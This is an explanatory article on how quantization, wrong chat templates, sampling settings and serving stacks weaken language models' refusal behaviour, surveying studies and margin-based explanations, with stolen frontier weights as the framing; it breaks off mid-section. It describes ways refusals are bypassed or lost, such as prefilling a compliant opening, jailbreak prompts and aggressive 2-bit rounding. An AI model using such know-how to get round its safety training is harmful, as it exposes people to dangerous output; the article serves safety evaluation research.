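# How quantization, wrong chat templates and serving errors weaken a model's safety behaviour, and what that means for stolen frontier models

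## What decides how a model behaves besides its weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program's output resembles what its developer wants. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and before release they test how reliably a model declines. They run those tests in one setup, with the weights at full precision (the number format used in training, usually 16 bits per weight), the text layout from training, settings they have tuned, and their own software on hardware they know.

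Many copies then run in some other setup. A person who wants a chat model on a laptop usually downloads a quantized version, meaning one whose weights someone has rounded to save memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the common case, a 4-bit copy in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. The copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable. Often a third party has made it with a single command, and people usually check only its capability.

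Large companies face a version of this with their own products. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company aims to give users answers of the same quality on all three.

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, will find it harder to reproduce the model's original behaviour, because they must run it on different hardware and without the developer's software. Any part of the model's caution that depended on the developer's setup may weaken or disappear.

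### From a request to an answer

A language model can only continue a sequence, so chat software first writes the whole conversation as one long text in a fixed layout, called the chat template. Special marker tokens in the template show where each speaker's turn starts and stops. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, compares two models built from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses an instruction marker on either side of the user's message, while Zephyr-7B uses a marker that names the speaker. Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it a model may continue the user's question instead of answering it.

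Chat templates have grown into small programs. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, with loops and conditions, and has to run again each time a message arrives, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post by NobodyWho, a company that makes software for running models locally. OpenAI designed a layout called harmony for its openly published gpt-oss models, with five speaker roles and three "channels" that separate private reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without this layout.

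A program called the tokenizer then cuts the formatted text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an ID number. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the model Falcon. A request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities comes to 19 tokens inside the template, and a stray space at the end adds a twentieth. The space raises the probability of a line break, among the three leading candidates for the next token, from 64.7% to 86.9%. The word "This", previously second at 19.7%, drops out of the three.

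Those probabilities are where the weights come in. The software combines the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, layer after layer. The intermediate results go by the name of activations. At the end stands one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there are two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2.

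The sampler picks the next token from this distribution. In greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, usually after discarding unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999. The software described in Hugging Face's *Generation* defaults to a temperature of 1.0, a k of 50 and no top-p cut. The order of these steps also matters, and NobodyWho complains that most configuration formats can't record it.

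The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of its reply. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference can change the rest of the answer. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals do. With greedy decoding and the first eight tokens of each reply fixed in advance, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals' token for token.

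The serving stack is all the software and hardware that turn a model's stored weights into answers. Anthropic's models do not fit on one chip, so the company splits each across tens of chips or more. It computes next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but part of Google's chip works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler may shift some operations to the higher precision. Servers also process many users' requests together in batches. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) treats the effect of batching on refusal as something to measure, and places deployment configuration "inside the safety envelope".

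### What a weights file holds

Little of this path is in the file people call "the weights". In Hugging Face's widely used *safetensors* format, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers (a tensor) with its name, number format, shape and position in the file, and it may include some free text. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format leaves out program code so that opening a stranger's file cannot run anything on the machine.

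In a typical safetensors release, the information besides the weights that decides how a model behaves is spread over many small companion files. The GGUF format puts most of it into one file. Under GGML's specification, *gguf.md*, that file is meant to include all the information needed to load a model. Running the model as its developer intended takes more, however, and NobodyWho lists several items that GGUF files still lack, including the formats for tool calls and, usually, the token that separates a model's reasoning from its answer.

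| Part | What it does | Safetensors release | GGUF file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with tensor names and shapes | Supply the numbers for the calculation | In the weights file | Inside |
| Tokenizer and special tokens | Turn text into ID numbers and back | Companion files | Inside |
| Chat template | Lays out the conversation | Companion file | Inside, if the converter included it |
| Sampling defaults | Set temperature, top-k and top-p | Companion file | Optional |
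| Model code | Carries out the calculation in the right order | In the serving software | In the serving software |
| Safety filters | Check requests and answers | Separate system | Separate system |

Even people who publish a model on purpose don't always document its chat template. Of the eight open models that Lin and colleagues studied in 2024, only four had a paper describing the template used in training, and only five included a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload.

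Model code is a larger gap, because tensor names and shapes only hint at how to compute with the weights. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss only in a compact 4-bit format called MXFP4. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* acknowledges that programmers had to adapt code written for other open models. OpenAI wanted these users to succeed, so it published two implementations of its own, one simple and one fast, and checked a third in vLLM, an open-source serving program.

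Safety filters may be the easiest part to overlook, since a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate program stepped in. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, has checks at three points: when a request comes in, when the system gathers documents to support an answer, and before the answer goes out. On a suite of 600 test cases, failures arose at different stages, not only at the final check. The test suite is the project's own, so the result is thin evidence about other systems, but the design shows that safety checks can sit entirely outside the weights.

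### Where refusals come from

After its first round of training, on a huge body of text, a model has no particular habit of refusing requests and continues whatever text it is given. Developers add the habit afterwards, generally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the answers they preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. The training examples are wrapped in the model's own chat template, which often includes a written instruction to be helpful and harmless. The habit is therefore stored in the weights, but the model learned it in this format, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why small departures from the template can have large effects.

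The habit of refusing also seems quite narrow. Kaya builds on two earlier findings. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, and Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the model's activations mediates it. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" rarely goes on to supply the harmful information, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" often does. Much therefore depends on the decision margin, which is how far the refusing token scores above the compliant one at the start of the reply. Anyone who can write the first words of the reply can also bypass the refusal. This is called prefilling, and it is an ordinary software feature that Hugging Face documents as a way to get answers in a particular data format.

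Safety training may also cover only some of a model's output. OpenAI did not train the reasoning of gpt-oss to the same safety standards as its final answers, and it tells developers not to show that reasoning to users. Only the template's channel markers separate the reasoning from the answers, so a program that mishandles the markers could show users the reasoning.

### How researchers measure refusal

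Researchers test a model's safety behaviour by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share it declines, and the attack success rate is the share it fulfils, usually after someone has tried to get round its training. AdvBench, from which Lin and colleagues drew 100 requests, is a common source, and other sets collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that users have written to stop a model from refusing. An attack success rate means little without the rate before the attack. Falcon-7B scored 84% in one of Lin's tests, but it had given harmful output for 73% of the same requests with nothing changed.

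To identify refusals, Lin and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and treated every reply without one as harmful. When they read 80 replies themselves, they found that the method had classified 74 correctly. One known weakness is that it counts gibberish as harmful, because gibberish contains none of these phrases.

More recent studies tend to use a second language model as judge. Kaya's judge read each request with the full reply and sorted replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent. Kaya then labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which copy had produced them. Judge and human agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, though, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap seems to come from replies that reached the study's limit of 128 tokens. The judge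 tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. One person's labels aren't definitive either, but a refusal rate evidently depends a good deal on who or what labels the replies, so rates from studies with different judges are hard to compare.

Verdicts on single prompts are also unstable. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for Kaya's 8-bit copies, although the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about one percentage point at most, which is within chance. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a copy has become less safe, and a shift in the rate over the same prompts is the better measure. Random sampling adds more noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and that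 ten or more samples per prompt bring reliability to 98%.

A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. XSTest, a standard test set, includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose. Kaya added 210 benign requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which detect models that respond more to a prompt's style than to its content.

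Official guidance is only starting to cover this area. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is backed by nine countries and the European Union. It treats prompt format and inference settings as part of a test's design. It advises evaluators to match the conditions in which people will use the model, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. But it is mostly about capability and explicitly excludes refusal testing.

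Most studies of altered setups measure refusal, probably because it is easy to count, but safety also includes other behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models for social bias, truthfulness and over-refusal, and five of them for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It compared each model used directly with the same model inside "scaffolds", programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and merges the partial answers, made the models less truthful and more biased but improved their over-refusal scores. Another, which alternates reasoning with actions, lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points overall, within the two-point margin that the researchers had set in advance as negligible.

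## How much does quantization change what a model refuses?

Quantization changes a model's weights, and its measured effect on refusal ranges from almost nothing to a very large drop. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, fell by more than 60 percentage points in one audit and by less than one point in another. The two audits tested builds that rounded the weights in different ways, which probably explains some of the gap. The researchers also counted refusals differently.

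### How rounding works

The simplest 4-bit method rounds each weight in a group to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. If a group of 64 weights ranges from -0.12 to 0.12, the levels are 0.24/15 = 0.016 apart. A weight of 0.0137 lies between the levels 0.008 and 0.024 and is rounded to 0.008, an error of -0.0057, or about 40% of its value. No error in this group can exceed 0.008, half the distance between levels, but that is large relative to a small weight.

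The file then holds a 4-bit code for each weight, plus the lowest level and step size that the software needs to turn each group's codes back into weights. If those two values take 16 bits each, a group of 64 weights takes up 64 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's chips, also comes to 4.5 bits per weight, because every 16 weights share one 8-bit scale.

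Using more bits quickly reduces the rounding error. The largest possible error in the example is below 0.0005 with 8 bits (256 levels) and 0.04 with 2 bits (four levels). A single extreme weight can also make rounding less accurate for the whole group. If one of the 64 weights were 0.6, the 16 levels would have to stretch from -0.12 to 0.6, the step would triple to 0.048, and a weight of 0.0137 would be rounded to 0.024.

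Rounding to the nearest level keeps each weight's error small, but the model's behaviour depends on what each layer puts out. The error in a layer's output is

Σ e(j)·x(j)

where e(j) is the rounding error of weight j and x(j) is the activation that multiplies it. An error does more damage where the activation is large, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. Some methods exploit this with calibration data: the person converting the model runs sample text through it, records the activations, and picks a rounding that keeps the layers' outputs close to the originals.

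| Format or method | How it chooses the rounded values | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 | Uses 16 unevenly spaced levels, closer together near zero, where most weights lie | Not needed |
| GGUF, for example Q4_K_M | Rounds small blocks with shared scales and keeps some sensitive tensors at higher precision | Optional |
| AWQ | Scales up the weights that meet large activations before rounding, so that they lose less | Needed |
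| GPTQ | Rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far | Needed |

In GGUF names, the digit gives the approximate number of bits, and a final S, M or L shows how much of the model stays at higher precision.

Calibration doesn't always help much. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes converting Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, to NVFP4. With simple rounding, the copy's most probable next token matched the original's at 96.66% of positions in held-out text. With the calibrated method that Reflection AI released, it matched at 96.82%. The calibration text was mostly software-engineering sessions, which suits a model built for coding. But calibration favours the behaviour found in its sample text, and coding sessions probably contain few refusals.

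### Stable quality, lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quantized models that still answer well also still refuse. It covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The formats were GGUF from 8 bits down to 2, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds, along with the reference versions. Each combination answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks, and tests of truthfulness and social bias.

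Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a quality check but fail a safety check. The quality measure was BERTScore, which scores how closely an answer resembles a reference text. To qualify, a build had to score no more than 2 points below the reference build on quality while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds qualified, with refusal rates down by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

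| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | -13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | -12.3 |
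| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | -2.1 | -11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this table. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, declined in quality and also refused less, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Refusal rates changed much less in the GGUF builds. When Kadadekar used a language model to judge the responses, the largest change was 2.7 points for Q4_K_M, 8.2 for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further checks, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest GGUF precision to consider, but only with a safety test.

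I would not put the whole gap between GGUF and the other two methods down to rounding.

Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through other libraries. Differences between those programs, such as how they format the conversation, could account for some of the lost refusals. The 8-point gain in quality for Llama-3.2-1B probably reflects how BERTScore works, since rounding gives a model no new ability.

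The general finding doesn't depend on that gap. Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure, making 36 pairs, and in each pair the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Pooling the models hides these differences. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also supports the finding. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical exam questions better than any other model tested, yet its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits.

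Kadadekar then searched for a warning sign inside the models, using the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their full-precision originals. None of four probes could pick out the dangerous builds:

- The model's uncertainty about its first token changed no more in dangerous builds than in harmless ones.
- The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original direction, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had stopped refusing.
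- Shifts in how confident the model was had almost no relation to the loss of refusals.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but they did so in safe and dangerous builds alike.

With only 17 models to compare, a moderate signal could have gone unnoticed.

The wording of the refusals was more useful. A model at full precision tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases, while the dangerous builds used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. Kadadekar combined four such features into a Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

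RTSI = Σ w(i)·φ(i)

Here φ(i) is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and w(i) is a weight that is larger for features more closely tied to lost refusals. The features are the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of distinct openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals spread over those openings, and their average length. A cutoff of 0.10 put 23 of the 45 quantized builds in a low-risk group, and none of the ten in the table were among them. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43.

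However, Kadadekar set the index's weights and cutoff on the same 45 builds, and warns that they need to be recalibrated for other setups. Counting distinct openings alone identified nine of the ten. Computing the index also requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

### The safest method depends on the model

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# and AQLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. QUIK leaves the most sensitive values unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM round groups of weights together, which lets them go as low as 2 bits. The researchers selected 1,067 questions from an existing safety set by keeping those a model was likely to deflect and removing poor ones by hand. A language model judged the replies and agreed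 with human raters 92% of the time.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits is also a poor guide to safety, since the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama was about as safe as the 4-bit AWQ build and safer than the 4-bit QUIP# build. According to Kaya, the study later grew to 66 quantized variants.

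Five linguists also rated some of the Llama builds. They judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, compared with 90.8% for 4-bit QUIK and 78.8% for 2-bit QUIP#. Some of the drop at 2 bits came from broken text, as replies with gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, but unsafe replies also rose, from 7.4% to 13.5%.

Rounding to 2 bits can also sharply reduce refusals when it is applied to the KV cache, the activations that serving software keeps in memory for earlier tokens while a model writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful requests. With the cache at 4 bits, the rates for DeepSeek-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B moved by about 2 percentage points at most. At 2 bits, Gemma's rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4% and Mixtral's from 37.5% to 6.6%.

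The small changes in overall rates at 4 bits hide many changes in which requests a model refuses. Mistral-7B's overall rate fell by 2.2 points, but it complied with 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused and began refusing others.

### Why audits disagree

In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness, in one of the first broad studies of the subject. Later researchers cite it for quite different views. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, summarise it as finding moderate quantization largely benign. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it as showing that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, a proposed defence for quantized models, cite it when describing such models as far more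 susceptible to attack.

Newer audits disagree just as much. Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2-1B on harmful requests from AdvBench, as did Abbas and colleagues. The refusal rate fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, but by only 0.4 points in Abbas and colleagues' NF4 build. The studies used different quantization methods and software, which evidently can produce copies of the same model that refuse at very different rates.

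The effect of quantization on refusals also varies between models quantized with the same method. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models below 2 billion parameters with NF4. The share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse rose significantly in four of them and fell significantly in none. The largest rise was 18.5 percentage points, for SmolLM2-1.7B, while in four models the share changed by about a point or less.

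How researchers count changes can matter as much as the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models at full precision and with NF4. They reported how many prompts changed outcome and how many refusals disappeared. Subtracting one from the other gives the refusals that the NF4 build gained:

| Model | Changed outcome | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
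|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades a model's guardrails, but by their own counts, total refusals fell only for Gemma, and by just three prompts. Their table is better evidence that quantization changes which requests a model refuses. Lost refusals still matter to anyone worried about those particular requests, but counting only the losses will make almost any change look harmful. Their detector also treated any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, although a reply that complies can contain those words.

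Abbas and colleagues worked out when a faulty detector can mislead. Call the share of real refusals that it recognises s, and the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone c. Let r be the true refusal rate, and let a prime mark the values for the quantized copy. Then

measured change = (s + c - 1)·(r′ - r) + (s′ - s)·r′ - (c′ - c)·(1 - r′)

If the detector has the same error rates on both copies, the last two terms are zero, and any detector better than chance can shrink the measured change but can't reverse its sign. If its error rates differ between the copies, the measured refusal rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose both copies refuse 80% of requests, but the detector recognises 90% of the original's refusals and only 80% of the quantized copy's, perhaps because the copy phrases them differently. With c unchanged, the measured refusal rate falls by 0.1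 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points.

In a sample of replies labelled by two people, a common phrase-matching detector found only a third of the refusals. The sample deliberately included replies on which the detector was known to fail, but it found only 60% of the refusals among the rest. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list lacked. Other refusals began after a long preamble, beyond the 200 characters that the detector read. After correcting the detector, Abbas and colleagues found that refusals fell by 4.7 points on average at 4 bits. Harmful compliance, estimated with the help of the human labels, rose by 2.6 points. That estimate is also uncertain, because the two annotators often disagreed before they settled on final labels.

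Kadadekar's dangerous builds varied the wording of their refusals more, which can cause a phrase list to miss them. The judge's labels give somewhat smaller losses than the table above, with changes of at most 51 points for GPTQ builds and 57 for AWQ builds. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, agreed with the first on 89.9% of them and left all ten builds in the same category. The collapse in refusals in the worst builds is therefore hard to dismiss as a detector error, although no human checked the labels.

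The measured effect also depends on the choice of prompts. On the safety set from which Kharinaev and colleagues drew their questions, AWQ and QUIK builds of Llama both scored 93.2% safe. On the harder questions selected from that set, they were nearly 4 points apart. The original Llama and a version with its refusals deliberately removed both averaged 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test. Such a test measures whether a model can identify what is safe, so it can miss a complete loss of refusal.

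Kharinaev and colleagues report that Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals. According to Abbas and colleagues, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for most models and that temperature had larger effects. Kaya compares quantized copies with copies given random perturbations of matched size.

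### Model size

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest models tested had under 2 billion parameters in Abbas and colleagues' study, about 7 billion in Kadadekar's, and 8 billion in Li, Huang and colleagues'. *Q-resafe* (2025), a repair method, includes tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Frontier models are far larger, so it matters whether larger models keep their refusals better when quantized.

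There are some signs that quantization changes what a model refuses. In the NF4 comparison above, the outcome changed on 6 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and on 21 for Llama-3.2-1B. Li, Shen and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-2 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The attack success rate for the 7B model rose from 28.1% to 32.5% on AdvBench and from 25% to 28% on a second set. For the 13B model it fell, from 9.0% to 8.3% and from 21% to 19%.

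I find this thin.

The changes are only a few points, and the comparison covers two models from one family. It also lists rates of 28.1% and 25% for the unquantized 7B model, but elsewhere the paper reports the same rates for the quantized version. Mistral-7B does not fit the pattern, with three times as many changed outcomes as the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. Among the eight tiny models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the largest lost the most refusals.

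Very few measurements exist for models above 70 billion parameters. Kharinaev and colleagues review two 2024 studies that quantized models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but those studies scored the models on multiple-choice questions and did not test refusal.

Reflection AI tested refusal on Beam, a mixture-of-experts model. Beam uses only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token, so about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters are active at a time. The original takes up 934 GiB, the 8-bit version 469 GiB and the NVFP4 version about 274 GiB. Reflection AI counted how often each version refused a harmful request or steered the conversation elsewhere, and how often it complied with a harmless one.

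| Version of Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These differences are tiny, and Beam became neither noticeably less cautious nor more so. But Reflection AI was testing its own product, and the test covers one model with an unusual structure. The results are also averages, which can hide changes on individual requests. The NVFP4 conversion also changed the model less than it could have, because Reflection AI rounded only the experts, which hold most of the weights, and kept the attention layers and the router that chooses between experts at their original precision. It also compared several recipes and released the one whose predictions stayed closest to the original's.

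The careful calibration took only about six hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, but it relied on 1,000 long sessions in Beam's own chat format and a correctly running copy of the original model as a reference.

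## Why can quantization change refusal while leaving ability almost intact?

Quantization methods try to keep a copy's weights or layer outputs close to the original's, and none of the common methods checks whether the copy still refuses. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fitting Is Not Enough* that existing methods mainly aim for numerical accuracy in the forward pass, the computation from input tokens to output scores. The usual check afterwards is likelihood, the probability the copy gives to a reference text, averaged over the text's tokens.

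That average can easily miss a lost refusal. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a first token that opens a refusal and 40% to one that opens a compliant reply, and rounding swaps the two. With greedy decoding, the model now complies. If the reference text is a 200-token refusal and the other 199 tokens keep their probabilities, the average log-likelihood falls by only ln(0.6/0.4)/200, or about 0.002 per token. The ordinary 4-bit copies that Kaya tested lost between 0.038 and 0.144 per token on harmless replies, so nobody would notice a further 0.002.

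### Close choices flip first

Whether rounding can change a choice depends on the decision margin, the lead of the preferred token over its rival. Let m be the margin of a refusing token over a compliant one in the original model. Let Δ(r) and Δ(c) be the amounts by which rounding changes their two scores. According to a proof in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026), the order of the two tokens flips exactly when

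Δ(c) - Δ(r) > m

If the refusing token scores 12.0 and the compliant one 11.6, the margin is 0.4. Rounding errors that raise the compliant score by 0.3 and lower the refusing score by 0.2 are enough to make the model comply. With a margin of 4, the same errors would not change the top choice. The top choice stays the same as long as every score moves by less than half the margin.

These errors differ from prompt to prompt, so a simple model treats them as random noise with an average of zero. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a choice with margin m flips with probability Φ(-m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 46% for a margin of 0.1σ, 16% for σ, and about 0.1% for 3σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) checked such a curve on two models that write many tokens in parallel, with weights and activations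 at 4 bits. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

The same pattern appears with more ordinary formats. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how often quantized builds of the decision model Clef-flash changed its answers. The original was less than 70% confident in its top answer on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the changed answers in the NVFP4 build and 98% in an 8-bit build. On the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident, the NVFP4 build changed 11 answers.

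Ability scores can hide even these flips, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports an extreme case in reward models, which score other models' answers. NF4 rounding flipped 3.99% of one model's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

Refusal is more exposed because the first few tokens usually settle it, whereas a different early word in the solution to a maths problem often leads to the same answer. Kaya measured how much those tokens matter by fixing the opening of a compliant reply and letting the original models continue:

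| Original model | Harmful replies, no tokens fixed | Two tokens fixed | Eight tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

For Llama, two tokens did almost as much as eight.

The width of the margin depends on the request and on the model. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals of openly harmful requests stayed intact as precision fell, while social bias in open-ended text got worse. It attributes this to safety training, which directly rewards refusing overt harm and so builds a wide margin there, but never trains the open-ended cases. This pattern can't hold for every model, since several of Kadadekar's builds stopped refusing openly harmful requests. Those models may have had narrow margins from the start, or their quantization errors may have been unusually damaging. Margins also depend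 on how familiar the input is. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, found margins below one on 4% of items from its own family of tasks and on 59% of items from public test sets. Jailbreak prompts probably narrow margins too, because they are designed to bring a model close to complying.

When quantization flips a close choice, the model outputs what was its second choice. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which tested models that call software tools, quantization mostly made existing mistakes more frequent, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to invent plausible tools at full precision, and quantization strengthened that tendency. The margin account also predicted that damage would build up late in long sessions, but the ratio of 4-bit to full-precision errors stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 throughout. For refusals,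 the comparable mistake is a compliant answer that the model already gives occasionally. Kaya cites a 2026 workshop paper by Razan and Shivam, which found that the refusals that broke were the ones that were weakest at full precision.

Noise with an average of zero is only one account of what rounding does. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them*, propose that it shrinks margins in a roughly linear way. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives their formula as

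m′ ≈ c·m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization and c is usually below one. The fit reportedly predicts flip rates for 16 language models. *HiFA4* (2026), a method for running the attention calculation at 4 bits, also found a narrower gap between the top two candidates, even on questions that every version answered correctly. The 8-bit and 6-bit builds in *Sirius-Tiamat* hardly shrank, with c at 1.00 and 0.99, so the amount of shrinkage evidently varies with the model and the number of bits.

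Shrinking, shifting and noise affect refusal differently. Shrinking alone cannot change a greedy choice, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive c leaves it positive. It does matter when the sampler draws at random. With two candidates at temperature 1, cutting the margin from 3 to 2.4 raises the less likely candidate's probability from 4.7% to 8.3%. Noise flips close choices both ways, so it can change many replies while barely changing the refusal rate, unless there are more close refusals than close compliances. The offset b moves every margin in the same direction. With c at 1 and b at -0.5, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 becomes a compliance, and no compliance becomes a refusal. A large change in the refusal rate therefore suggests a shift shared by many prompts.

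### Kaya's test of the rounding error

Kaya's November 2026 study examined where such a shift comes from. Safety training may leave refusal so fragile that any disturbance of the weights shifts it in the same direction, or the direction may depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

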